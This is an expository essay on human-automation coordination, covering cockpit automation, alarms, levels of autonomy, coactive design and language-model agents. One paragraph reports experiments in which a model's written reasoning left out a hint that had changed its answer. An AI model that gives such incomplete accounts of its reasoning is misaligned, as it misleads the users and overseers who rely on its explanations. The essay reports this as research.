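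Sarter and Woods then observed ten crews in training over fifteen simulator sessions. Most learned the basics quickly, but in the later sessions they still had trouble with how the modes worked together. In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown such cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and the researchers built problems from the survey into the flight.

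Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than fourteen fell short on seven other tasks. One of these was to explain how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle will push the power back up unless the pilot disconnects it, and sixteen pilots left out this step. Two of the sixteen said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case, which could work, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the power to return would think of it in time.

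The pilots' choice of controls is more direct evidence of clumsiness than these answers, which show gaps in knowledge that lead to surprises but do not measure workload. For a climb soon after take-off, eleven of the fourteen experienced pilots used a simpler panel of knobs and buttons instead of programming the computer, which would have kept them looking down at a keyboard while the plane was close to the ground. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, eleven of the fourteen programmed the computer because they felt they had enough time. Pilots also tended to abandon the more complex modes in busy airspace, and they called this "escaping" from the computer.

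### The substitution myth

Buyers often install such systems to relieve overworked staff, expecting the machine to take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Sidney Dekker and Woods criticised this belief in 2002 as the substitution myth. Even automating an alarm clock can change the errors people make. According to Woods and colleagues, someone setting a clock with hands might be a few minutes out, whereas someone setting a digital one can be wrong by exactly twelve hours by confusing morning with evening.

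Lintern and Motavalli describe a more serious case. US military staff used to schedule by hand the flights that evacuated patients from where they first received care. An automated scheduler produced better schedules for large problems, with less effort. But urgent requests often disrupted the schedule, for instance when a seriously ill patient had to go straight to a particular hospital. By building the schedule themselves, staff had learned which aircraft were available and where the conflicts lay, so they could rearrange it. With the automated scheduler, they no longer learned this and were poorly prepared for urgent requests. The scheduler was also clumsy, because it saved effort in planning but made emergencies harder to handle.

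The expectation does less harm when nothing else depends on how the person did the task, as when a nurse works out a dose on a calculator.

### Poor feedback or too much automation?

Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that clumsy automation results from poor feedback rather than too much automation, so the obvious remedy of automating less is based on a misdiagnosis.

A result from Sarter and Woods fits his argument. During the simulated approach to San Francisco, they cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display indicated the failure only by removing some markings. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A clear warning could have alerted them sooner without reducing the automation.

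Woods and colleagues describe a similar fault in a device that controls the flow of heart drugs during surgery. Doctors might set up six at once. The alarms were most frequent when the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, which was also when the doctors were busiest. The same fault could produce several messages, and the device gave little sign of whether any drug was flowing. In a series of incidents, patients received drugs while their doctors believed the device was off. The doctors did not realise that the device was causing the changes they saw, but they treated the effects, and no patient came to harm.

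Norman's argument explains surprises better than it explains clumsiness as a whole. An anaesthetist who could see exactly what her monitor was doing would still need three menu selections to measure cardiac output. Better observability makes it easier to see what a machine is doing and what it will do next, but it would not shorten that sequence. More automation can sometimes remove such steps. For example, if air traffic control's instructions went directly into the flight computer, the pilot would have to check them but not type them.

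### The work of using and checking answers

With an oracle-style aid, the user has to ask for an answer, supply the facts and check the result, usually just when she has to decide. A routine medical case may need few facts and only a glance at the answer. In a hard case, she has more findings to enter and the answer is harder to check, all while her patient may be getting worse.

Suppose a doctor takes 3 minutes to choose a treatment in a routine case and 8 minutes in a hard one. With a program that already has the patient's records, she can check a routine answer in 1 minute. In a hard case, she still has to work through the problem herself and then spend another 2 minutes comparing her answer with the program's. On a day with 40 routine cases and 5 hard ones, the program reduces her work from 160 minutes to 90. But if the five hard cases arrive in the same hour, it raises her work in that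 hour from 40 minutes to 50.

She can easily get those minutes back by not checking the program's answers. The chance that she rejects a wrong answer, r in the formula for joint accuracy, would then fall when she is busiest. If the program is also wrong more often in hard cases, she would be least likely to catch its errors when the patient most needs her to. The hospital might not notice, because its figures would show her seeing more patients.

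Software engineers face a version of this problem when automated systems fail. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed incidents from the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 reports. Courtney Nash, who heads the VOID, searched it for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "self-heal", then narrowed the 459 candidates to 189. In 75% of these, people had to intervene to resolve the incident. Automation played several roles, including contributing to the failure and hindering the repair.

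The 75% is not the share of all software faults that need human help, because a fault that automation fixes quietly may never become an incident to report. The analysis also covers automation in general, which mostly carries out operations rather than recommending answers. It does support the narrower point that automation often leaves people with work to do during an outage, when they are least able to take on more.

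The same could happen with AI-generated code. An engineer who writes a program herself learns how it works in the process. If she accepts generated code after a quick look, she avoids that effort in an ordinary week but may have to make it during an outage, while customers wait. A thorough review would move the work back to the quieter period but take up some of the time she had saved.

### Asking in ordinary language

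Conversational systems remove some of this burden. A doctor using a chatbot does not have to learn INTERNIST-1's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, and a pilot who could state a new route in plain English would not have to guess which format the software accepts. Such a system could largely solve the problem described in many of the survey's 54 reports of rejected data. If it can also read the patient's records or the aircraft's instruments, the user has fewer facts to supply.

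But when a computer rejects an entry, the pilot at least knows that something is wrong. A conversational system might get his request wrong and carry on, so he would need to check its interpretation as well as its proposal. Speaking can also interfere with other work. An anaesthetist calling out blood pressures to a surgeon cannot easily talk to a computer at the same time.

Asking questions in ordinary language does little to reduce the work of checking each answer, and it could increase the total. Doctors had good reason to ask seldom when asking took an hour, but now that it takes ten seconds, they may ask about every patient and have many more answers to check. This extra work makes the system clumsy if doctors have to do it when they are already busy. A doctor can review a chatbot's suggestions in the quiet period before her clinic opens, but if she reads them beside a patient whose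 blood pressure is falling, she has to take her attention off the patient.

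## What makes a machine a team player

A human assistant beside that patient would see the blood pressure falling and save an unrelated suggestion for later. A team player is a machine designed to coordinate with people in this way as well as do its own task. An early use of the phrase is in the title of a NASA report, *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991).

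### NASA's fault-management programs

Jane Malin of NASA's Johnson Space Center, Debra Schreckenghost of the MITRE Corporation, Woods and others evaluated programs that NASA was developing to help manage faults in space systems as they happened. The programs were meant to share the work of noticing a fault, finding its cause and limiting the damage while the system kept running.

*Behind Human Error* describes a diagnostic program for the same kind of work, which Woods and others had examined in 1991. The program displayed each sensor reading as a number. When something happened, the affected number turned from white to red while the program tested the component, then purple once it had diagnosed an abnormal condition. Woods and colleagues point out that an operator who noticed the purple number knew the reading was abnormal, but not in what way or why the program had flagged it. He had to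 put the evidence together himself by thinking of other readings that might matter, remembering which windows held them and opening those windows one after another. Soon he also had to clear old windows off the screen or risk missing the next event.

The NASA work led to what Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992), in *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, call a new perspective on the user, as one of several subsystems that share a job. This perspective serves the user better than MYCIN did, because an engineer who connects two programs has to specify what each must receive from the other and when, and should take the same care with the user. *User as intelligent agent*, written by Schreckenghost and Malin for a 1993 conference, adds that many apparent interface problems are really problems with the underlying information.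 For example, if a diagnostic program never passes on which readings led to its diagnosis, changing the display's colours won't give the operator that information.

### Observability and directability

Eleven years after the NASA report, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduced the idea to two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability is how well people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, in relation to the state of whatever it is controlling. Directability is how easily people can redirect a machine's work while it is under way, when they see a need to step in.

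Each property is of limited use without the other. A doctor could change the settings of the device that controlled heart drugs during surgery, but she had no reason to, because she could hardly tell whether any drug was flowing. The engineer using the circuit layout program could only have let it finish or done the whole layout himself, even if he had watched it place every part and seen the trouble coming.

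Christoffersen and Woods also argue that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. The operating-room staff who rebuilt their "normal" screen before every operation are one example. It is hard to know how many systems depend on such efforts, because incident reports don't record the cases where they succeed.

### What people do when they work together

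Observability and directability are properties of the machine, but Klein, Woods and their colleagues also asked what coordination requires of everyone involved. They began with coordination between people, taking much of their account from the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of how two people manage a conversation. Each has to follow what the other is saying while preparing a reply, and both have to time their turns without a script or a leader. Klein and colleagues extended the analysis using relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football. They cautioned that conversation is an imperfect model because it leaves out following a plan, taking orders and acting in precise synchrony.

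Joint activity has two criteria. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. As Woods put it in 2002, "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." A doctor and a program that each diagnose the same patient and then compare answers are engaged in little joint activity, because neither influences the other's work until it is finished.

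People who enter a joint activity make what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work that coordination requires. Each party gives up some immediate goals for the sake of the joint activity, helps repair misunderstandings, and tells the others before dropping out.

Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way, so he follows Alice, who does. Once Alice has agreed, she drives more slowly and passes up a shortcut that would be hard to follow. Now suppose a friend makes the arrangement and Bob is not sure Alice has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off by himself, and she may circle back to look for him. Or Bob might take one wrong turn, and Alice might conclude that he now knows the way and leave him. Both drivers behave sensibly given what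 they believe, but neither knows what the other is committed to.

Besides the compact, the parties need mutual predictability, meaning each can anticipate fairly accurately what the others will do and how long it will take. Shared procedures help, partly because they make silence informative. If a nurse always calls out when a reading is abnormal, a surgeon who hears nothing can assume the reading is normal. The parties also need mutual directability, so that each can redirect the others as conditions change.

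Common ground makes much of this possible. The two anaesthetists relied on it when they exchanged a few words about a heart rate. Klein and colleagues stress that it is a process of testing, updating and repairing what people believe they share, rather than fixed knowledge. What they share includes what they knew before they started, what has happened since, and where the work stands now. A program can start with a great deal of knowledge, as MYCIN did, but know very little about what has happened since or where the work stands.

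Keeping common ground takes effort, even with good equipment. During a US Army exercise that Klein, Woods and their co-authors observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned to check.

### Ten challenges for designers

In 2004 Klein, Woods and three co-authors turned this account into ten challenges in building a machine that is a team player. They listed each challenge separately, but several concern the same function. The examples in the table are invented.

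| Function | Challenges | A machine that meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to shared work | Enter into a Basic Compact; negotiate goals; plan collaboratively | A flight planner offers a draft route, revises it when the dispatcher puts connecting passengers ahead of fuel, and warns her if it can no longer get weather data |
| Being readable | Be predictable; reveal status and intentions | A flight computer displays a coming mode change, and the reason for it, before it changes mode |
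| Reading others | Model what the others are doing and intend; interpret their signals | An operating-room monitor registers that the anaesthetist has already treated a slow heart and does not prompt her to treat it |
| Accepting direction | Be directable | A drug pump accepts a new upper limit in the middle of an operation and keeps to it |
| Saving people effort | Help manage attention; keep down the cost of coordination | A device combines six alarms from one blocked tube into one message |

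Meeting some of the challenges makes others harder to meet. A machine that adapts to its user's habits may become harder for her to predict, and she may then hesitate to adjust her own way of working because the machine could change again. Showing more of a machine's status also takes up more of her attention. A flight management computer that displayed every calculation would confuse pilots nearly as much as one that displayed none.

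To make machines directable, "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) recommends policies, which are rules that limit what a machine may do and that people can change without rewriting its code. A doctor who trusts a pump to make small adjustments but not large ones could set a limit to match. The pump would also become somewhat more predictable, since she would know that the dose could not go above the limit, whatever the pump calculated.

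### Ice on the wing

Klein, Woods and their co-authors illustrate the problem of managing attention with ice on an aircraft's wings. If more ice forms on one wing than the other, that wing produces less lift and begins to drop. The autopilot steers against the roll and keeps the aircraft level, so the pilots may not realise that anything is wrong, even as it steers harder and harder. When the autopilot nears the limit of the correction it can apply, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. They may do so too late or unprepared, and the aircraft can swing far off its path. According to the 2004 article, this general problem has contributed to several aviation incidents and accidents.

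Suppose the autopilot can apply up to 20 degrees of correction and the ice requires half a degree more every minute. The autopilot reaches its limit after 40 minutes. A human co-pilot flying by hand would probably have said well before then that the aircraft kept pulling to the left.

An autopilot designed as a team player would display its correction from early on, since it should need almost none in smooth air. The pilots could then see at a glance that the correction was growing and how much more the autopilot could apply. If the autopilot was going to reach its limit, it would alert them while they still had time to leave the icy air, and show which way the aircraft would roll when they took the controls.

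The usual solution is an alarm with a fixed threshold, such as 10 degrees. In rough air, gusts might require 12 degrees for a second or two, and the alarm would sound repeatedly although nothing was wrong. Slow icing would set it off 20 minutes before the limit, perhaps sooner than the crew needs. But if the ice required another 4 degrees every minute, the alarm would leave the crew only two and a half minutes. A higher threshold would reduce false and early alarms but give even less warning of fast icing, and a lower one would do the reverse.

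A better alarm would depend on how much time is left. If the current correction is c degrees and it is growing by g degrees a minute, the autopilot has

(20 − c) / g

minutes before it reaches its limit. Suppose the crew needs five minutes to prepare. In slow icing, the alarm should sound at 17.5 degrees, because (20 − 17.5) / 0.5 = 5. In fast icing, it should sound as soon as the autopilot can measure the trend, because even the full 20 degrees will last only five minutes.

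This rule is still crude. The autopilot has to distinguish a steady build-up of ice from a run of gusts, and five minutes is only a guess at what the crew needs. Pilots with nothing else to do might be ready in two minutes, while pilots talking to air traffic control on the way in to land might need ten. Without information about how busy the pilots are, the autopilot will again alert some crews too early and others too late. To time the alarm well, it would have to model the pilots as well as the aircraft, which is one of the other challenges on the list.

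### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call any machine a teammate, and even supporters of the idea had doubts. Woods and Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, argued that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that the difference will always cause trouble for designers. The 2004 article conceded that no machine then in existence or in prospect could enter fully into a Basic Compact, but suggested that future machines might manage a limited one, as a young child or a novice can. Such a partner takes things literally, anticipates poorly and misses nuance, so the others have to make allowances for it.

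Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to computers and robots, were more sceptical. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), they argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people would therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They preferred robots designed to complement people. Shneiderman also rejects the teammate model. He wants people to remain responsible for what their software does, and he worries that designers who imitate a human partner will neglect what computers do best, such as searching huge databases and displaying a lot of information at once.

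Defenders reply that the requirements hold whatever one calls the machine. The icing example supports them, because an autopilot is a tool by almost anyone's definition, and its pilots still need to know when it is nearing the limit of its ability to compensate for the ice. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* uses observability, directability, predictability and common ground as topics for interviews with experienced practitioners. Engineers can then draw up requirements for a particular system from the interviews. They can also use a related method, interdependence analysis, to work out step by step where the person and the machine need to see or redirect each other's work.

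Only some of the requirements for a team player also describe a good tool. A tool can be observable, directable and predictable, and it can avoid wasting its user's time. Shneiderman would probably accept all of these. It is much less obvious that a tool should negotiate its goals or commit itself to a joint activity. If a drug pump's goals conflict with the doctor's, most people would want the pump to follow her instructions within fixed safety limits, without negotiating. The teammate model makes a practical difference mainly when a machine has some freedom to decide what to do next.

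Machines increasingly have that freedom. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that more intelligent systems need more collaborative skill, not less. A calculator's user can anticipate everything it does that matters to her. A program that can rewrite a hundred files by itself gives its user much more to keep track of, and this will matter even more if the program is better at the task than she is.

Calling a program a teammate can still do harm. A user who thinks of it that way may expect it to keep its side of a Basic Compact, for instance by alerting her when it can no longer do its part. If it continues without alerting her, she may be worse off than someone who thought of it as a tool and checked it. A cautious designer could therefore try to meet the requirements without using the word "teammate".

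### Assistants and agents built on language models

Language models have made the most obvious progress in interpreting signals. The 2004 paper stated that few machines could make much sense of their users' signals. A chatbot can now interpret a vague or abbreviated request that no program of that time could have handled. It still can't interpret signals that don't reach it, so it usually misses a doctor's hesitation or glance at the monitor.

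Agents, which use a language model to carry out a series of actions, are also easier to direct than older programs. A programmer can stop a coding agent halfway through a job and correct it in a sentence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when they saw a need, which is close to what Christoffersen and Woods had in mind. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

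The evidence on common ground is less favourable. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of conversations between people and language models. The models were one-third as likely as people to start a clarification and one-sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures to establish common ground predicted later breakdowns.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and revealed the same instruction piece by piece over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39%. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too soon and then stick to it when later information contradicted it. The gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task also grew much wider. Another model played the user,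 and a real person might have noticed the wrong guesses and corrected them. But she would then be doing most of the repair work that a Basic Compact divides between the parties.

Newer agents may do better. Anthropic also reported that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. Asking is at least the right kind of behaviour, but we can't tell from the number of questions whether it asked the right ones.

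Models do worse at revealing their status and intentions. An agent can list its steps as it works, and many agents will write a plan for the user to amend before they start, which allows some collaborative planning. But in experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues, a model's written reasoning often left out a hint that had changed its answer. A user who reads an agent's plan can therefore know what it proposes to do but be wrong about why.

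Whether this coordination is worth the effort depends on the task and the tools. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. That time included writing requests, waiting and checking results, and the programmers evidently misjudged how much time these steps took. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR thought it likely that newer tools saved programmers time, but could not measure the saving reliably, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to take on tasks without AI.

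## Machine autonomy and interdependence

Designers may hope to avoid the work of coordination by making the machine autonomous. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) object that people use the word "autonomous" for both self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to act without help, and self-directedness, which is the freedom people give it to act without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a whole room is self-sufficient for that job, but it has little self-directedness if its owner insists on steering it.

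Suppose a hospital buys a robot to deliver medicines. If it can't find its way and a porter has to steer it, it has little competence or freedom and is a burden, since the porter could carry the medicines himself. If the hospital lets it roam although it can't detect a wet floor, it has more freedom than competence, and the staff are trusting it too much. If it can travel safely but a porter still has to walk beside it, the staff are relying on it too little. Even if it is both competent and free to move on its own, the nurses may not know where it is, why it has stopped or when the medicine will arrive.

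Because a failure would have been so costly, NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' capacity for autonomous action and instead had a sizeable team of engineers direct them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance and treat it as an error, the counterpart of over-trust.

Directing the rover closely may have been good judgement, though. Suppose a closely directed rover covers 50 metres a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of getting stuck for good. It will last 1,000 days on average and cover 50 kilometres. If letting it drive itself doubled the daily distance but tripled the risk, it would last about 333 days and cover only 33 kilometres. Autonomy is worthwhile in this example only if it increases daily distance by a larger factor than risk. However, engineers can hardly measure the risk without letting the rover drive itself.

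### Seven myths

Bradshaw and colleagues, who include Woods, name seven beliefs about autonomy that they consider myths:

- Autonomy has a single dimension.
- "Levels of autonomy" are a useful scientific basis for planning development.
- Autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a machine.
- Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
- Full autonomy, once achieved, ends the need for people and machines to collaborate.
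- More autonomous machines simply substitute for human capability or multiply it.
- Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Several of these beliefs overlap. The belief about substitutes is the substitution myth. The beliefs about levels and collaboration affect design most directly.

### What the levels were for

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale of machine autonomy in a 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater robots. They did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do such work alone, but they wanted some of the benefits of autonomy. At level 1 of their ten levels, the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, as MYCIN did, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the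 computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

Most later authors reprint Sheridan's levels of automation only as a ten-line list. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table ran to three pages, described what the human and the computer each did at every level, and used arrows to show how one function led to another. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

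In the same year, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model with four types of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each type could be automated to a different level. For example, a weather system could gather and analyse data automatically but leave the choice of route to the pilot. Designers would judge each combination by its effects on human performance. Other researchers worked on adaptive automation, which *Human-automation interaction research* (2013) describes as reassigning functions between human and machine in real time to manage workload and improve performance.

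These refinements address the objection that one fixed number cannot describe a whole machine, but Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are reliably ordered. A computer that offers options seems less autonomous than one that chooses, but it may have more influence over the decision than its level suggests if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. A level 6 machine is also hard to describe with one number. It is fully self-sufficient because it can do the whole task, but it has almost no self-directedness because it acts only at the human's request and subject to her veto.

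The scale also leaves out some kinds of help, such as the program that only reminds a doctor of organisms her prescription does not cover. This program fits neither level 1, where the computer offers no assistance, nor level 2, where it offers a set of treatments. A designer who worked up the scale looking for improvements would never come to it.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined how the armed services were using these scales. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. Military planners had turned the levels into roadmaps, as if a vehicle operated at one level for a whole mission and the next level were the next thing to build. In practice, a drone might hold its course by itself while a person interprets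 its pictures, and the division of work might change a minute later. The task force thought the roadmaps drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services had to add staff to make up for their shortcomings.

It proposed that designers, instead of using levels, examine what each user needs, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and the trade-offs of each design choice. For example, a planner that finds the best route in expected conditions may cope worse with unexpected ones.

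The task force concluded that the services were making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic take-off and landing. Bradshaw and colleagues quote its report at length to support their case, but the agreement is less independent than it looks, because Woods was a member of the task force. However, its members also included retired senior officers and engineers from defence companies, who had no obvious attachment to his school of thought.

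### The debate of 2018

David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on the dispute. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. His critics Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning say he also accepted that individual experiments had given inconsistent results. He still defended levels as handy and the best thing researchers had to offer designers, and he wanted finer-grained models rather than a fresh start.

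The strongest evidence on his side was Linda Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. If that pattern is dependable, a designer can use it to anticipate this drop in performance before building anything.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the pattern might not hold outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning added a fifth, their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was positive in one of these five experiments, negative in one and zero in three. Only one of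 the five had a correlation for performance after people returned to manual work, and it was also zero.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a small experiment could produce one even if automation had a real effect. The meta-analysis ranked two conditions differently only when the difference was statistically significant. Still, using levels to design a control room requires evidence from control rooms, and these studies provide very little.

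Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines wrote policies defining levels of cockpit automation, then dropped the definitions because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit on a single scale. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson and colleagues worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or a single one, and which crew member should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

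SAE International, an engineering standards body, did adopt six levels for driving automation. Levels may suit this use better. A driver needs to know whether she has to watch the road, and she can learn this from a simple category, even if it doesn't help the engineer designing the car. But a car's level is an incomplete guide to what the car will do, because the SAE levels exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

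### Does full autonomy end collaboration?

NASA had a good reason to seek autonomy for distant spacecraft, because signals take so long to reach them that a craft may have to deal with an urgent problem before anyone on Earth can help. Bradshaw and colleagues think that researchers then treated complete independence as the goal everywhere, often hoping to save on salaries. They point out that the most demanding deployments, such as military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots, have all involved skilled people in crucial roles.

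Bradshaw and colleagues' argument is partly about definitions. They write that no machine or person can do every task in every situation, so strictly speaking nothing is autonomous. A defender of autonomy can accept this and reply that owners only need a machine, such as a thermostat, to do one well-defined job without help. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that some factory jobs fit this description.

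A better argument concerns work that other people depend on. A colleague who does excellent work alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a nuisance on a team whose goals keep changing. A hospital delivery robot might complete every trip without help and still cause trouble if a nurse cannot redirect it to a patient who has suddenly got worse, and making the robot more self-sufficient would not solve that problem.

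Machines that rarely need help may still need many people on standby. Suppose a company runs 500 driverless taxis and each needs a minute of remote help once every ten hours. That is 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person could almost manage if the requests were evenly spaced. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 200 cars need help at once, one person would take over three hours to reach the last passenger. The company could design the cars to handle dead traffic lights, but it would still need spare staff for problems it had not foreseen.

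### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

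A separate Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack. But in the war's first 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

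In 2014 Robert Hoffman, John Hawley and Jeffrey Bradshaw used the shootdowns as a case study of the myths. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had studied Patriot crews for years. He thought the Army had automated the system without enough thought for what work this left to the crews, and had then trained them too little for that work. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues argue more generally in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018) that military buyers expect automation to reduce training, but that it requires highly proficient operators.

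The case fits the school's account well, since the people in the loop did not catch the error. But it does not show that the automation alone was the cause. The battery that fired on the Tornado also lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the air traffic. With that equipment, or with a working identification signal from the aircraft, the crew might have held fire.

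### Doyle's Catch

The Patriot system had met its tests before the war. In 2016 Woods named the gap between a demonstration and a system that works in the field "Doyle's Catch", after John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology. With modern simulation and prototyping tools, engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough, but most of the remaining work lies in coping with real conditions.

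Suppose the delivery robot completes all 50 trips in a demonstration. Even if the trips were a fair sample, a failure rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with that record. They are probably not a fair sample, because the company's engineers chose the corridor and kept it clear.

Doyle's Catch is a warning about how much work remains after a demonstration, but designers sometimes finish that work. In 2007, several cars drove themselves around a mock town in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Thirteen years later, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

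### Coactive design

Coactive design is an alternative to dividing work by levels. Johnson and colleagues begin with interdependence, the ways in which each party relies on the other during the work. Interdependence is "hard" when the task cannot go ahead without it, and "soft" when one party could manage alone but does better with help, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they handle soft interdependence.

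The designer finds these relations by listing the steps of a task and writing down what each party needs from the other at each one. Johnson and colleagues worked through an abstract example based on level 6 of the old scale. The table applies their entries to an invented program that reroutes flights for an airline dispatcher.

| Step | What the dispatcher needs from the program | What the program needs from the dispatcher |
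|---|---|---|
| Find routes | Whether it is working and available | A request; news of current conditions; whether she is free to respond |
| Choose a route | The list of routes, the factors that separate them and a ranking | A request; her preferences, such as saving fuel over saving time |
| Send it to the crew | A route to approve, the reasons for it and the program's confidence | Her approval; any limits she wants to set |
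| Report back | Whether the crew has changed course, how the flight is going and whether the weather has changed | What to report, when, how and to whom |

Her approval is a hard requirement because the program cannot send the route without it. Her preferences are a soft requirement because the program could choose a route without them, though probably a worse one.

A designer can use the table to examine a change before making it. Suppose the program starts choosing a route without waiting for a request. The table shows that the dispatcher loses her chance to direct the choice and may no longer see the other routes, whereas the old scale shows only progress. If connecting passengers matter more than fuel that evening, she can convey this only by rejecting the program's route. The designer can then decide whether the time saved justifies these losses, or add a way for her to state her preferences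 in advance.

Johnson and colleagues say interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power", but their 2011 article offers only the worked example and doesn't test the claim. The table is also only as complete as the designer's knowledge of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who favor abandoning levels of automation, warn that researchers could become just as fixated on teamwork or trust.

### The robotics challenge

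The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, publicly tested the method. In the finals, robots had to do eight tasks suited to a damaged industrial plant, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators were out of sight and worked over a deliberately poor communications link. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, finished first or second in each of the competition's three phases. In the finals its robot completed all eight tasks in about 50 minutes, compared with about 44 for the winning team, from the Korean university KAIST.

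IHMC's designers used a more detailed interdependence table. For each step they recorded what the robot could do reliably, what the operator could do, and where either could help the other. To turn a valve, for instance, the robot has to locate, reach and grip it. If the robot sometimes misjudges the valve's position, the designers can let the operator correct the estimate on a three-dimensional display and preview the arm's movement before it starts. The robot can then turn valves it doesn't recognise without the operator having to steer every joint.

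In a 2017 account of the competition, the team reported that coactive design had helped it concentrate its limited time on the problems most critical to success. It also listed hardware and software lessons and acknowledged that the schedule left little room for experiments. Several other teams used the same Boston Dynamics Atlas robot and finished behind IHMC, so the robot itself does not explain the result. But IHMC also had long experience with software for walking robots, and its operators may have been more skilled or practised more. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which largely avoided the risk of falling. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give comparable operators the same robot and walking software, and vary only the design of how operators and robot work together.

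## The critique of explainable AI

In 2015, DARPA began planning a research program on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. These systems find patterns in large sets of examples, so their designers cannot print the rules a system applied, as MYCIN's designers could, and have to construct explanations in other ways.

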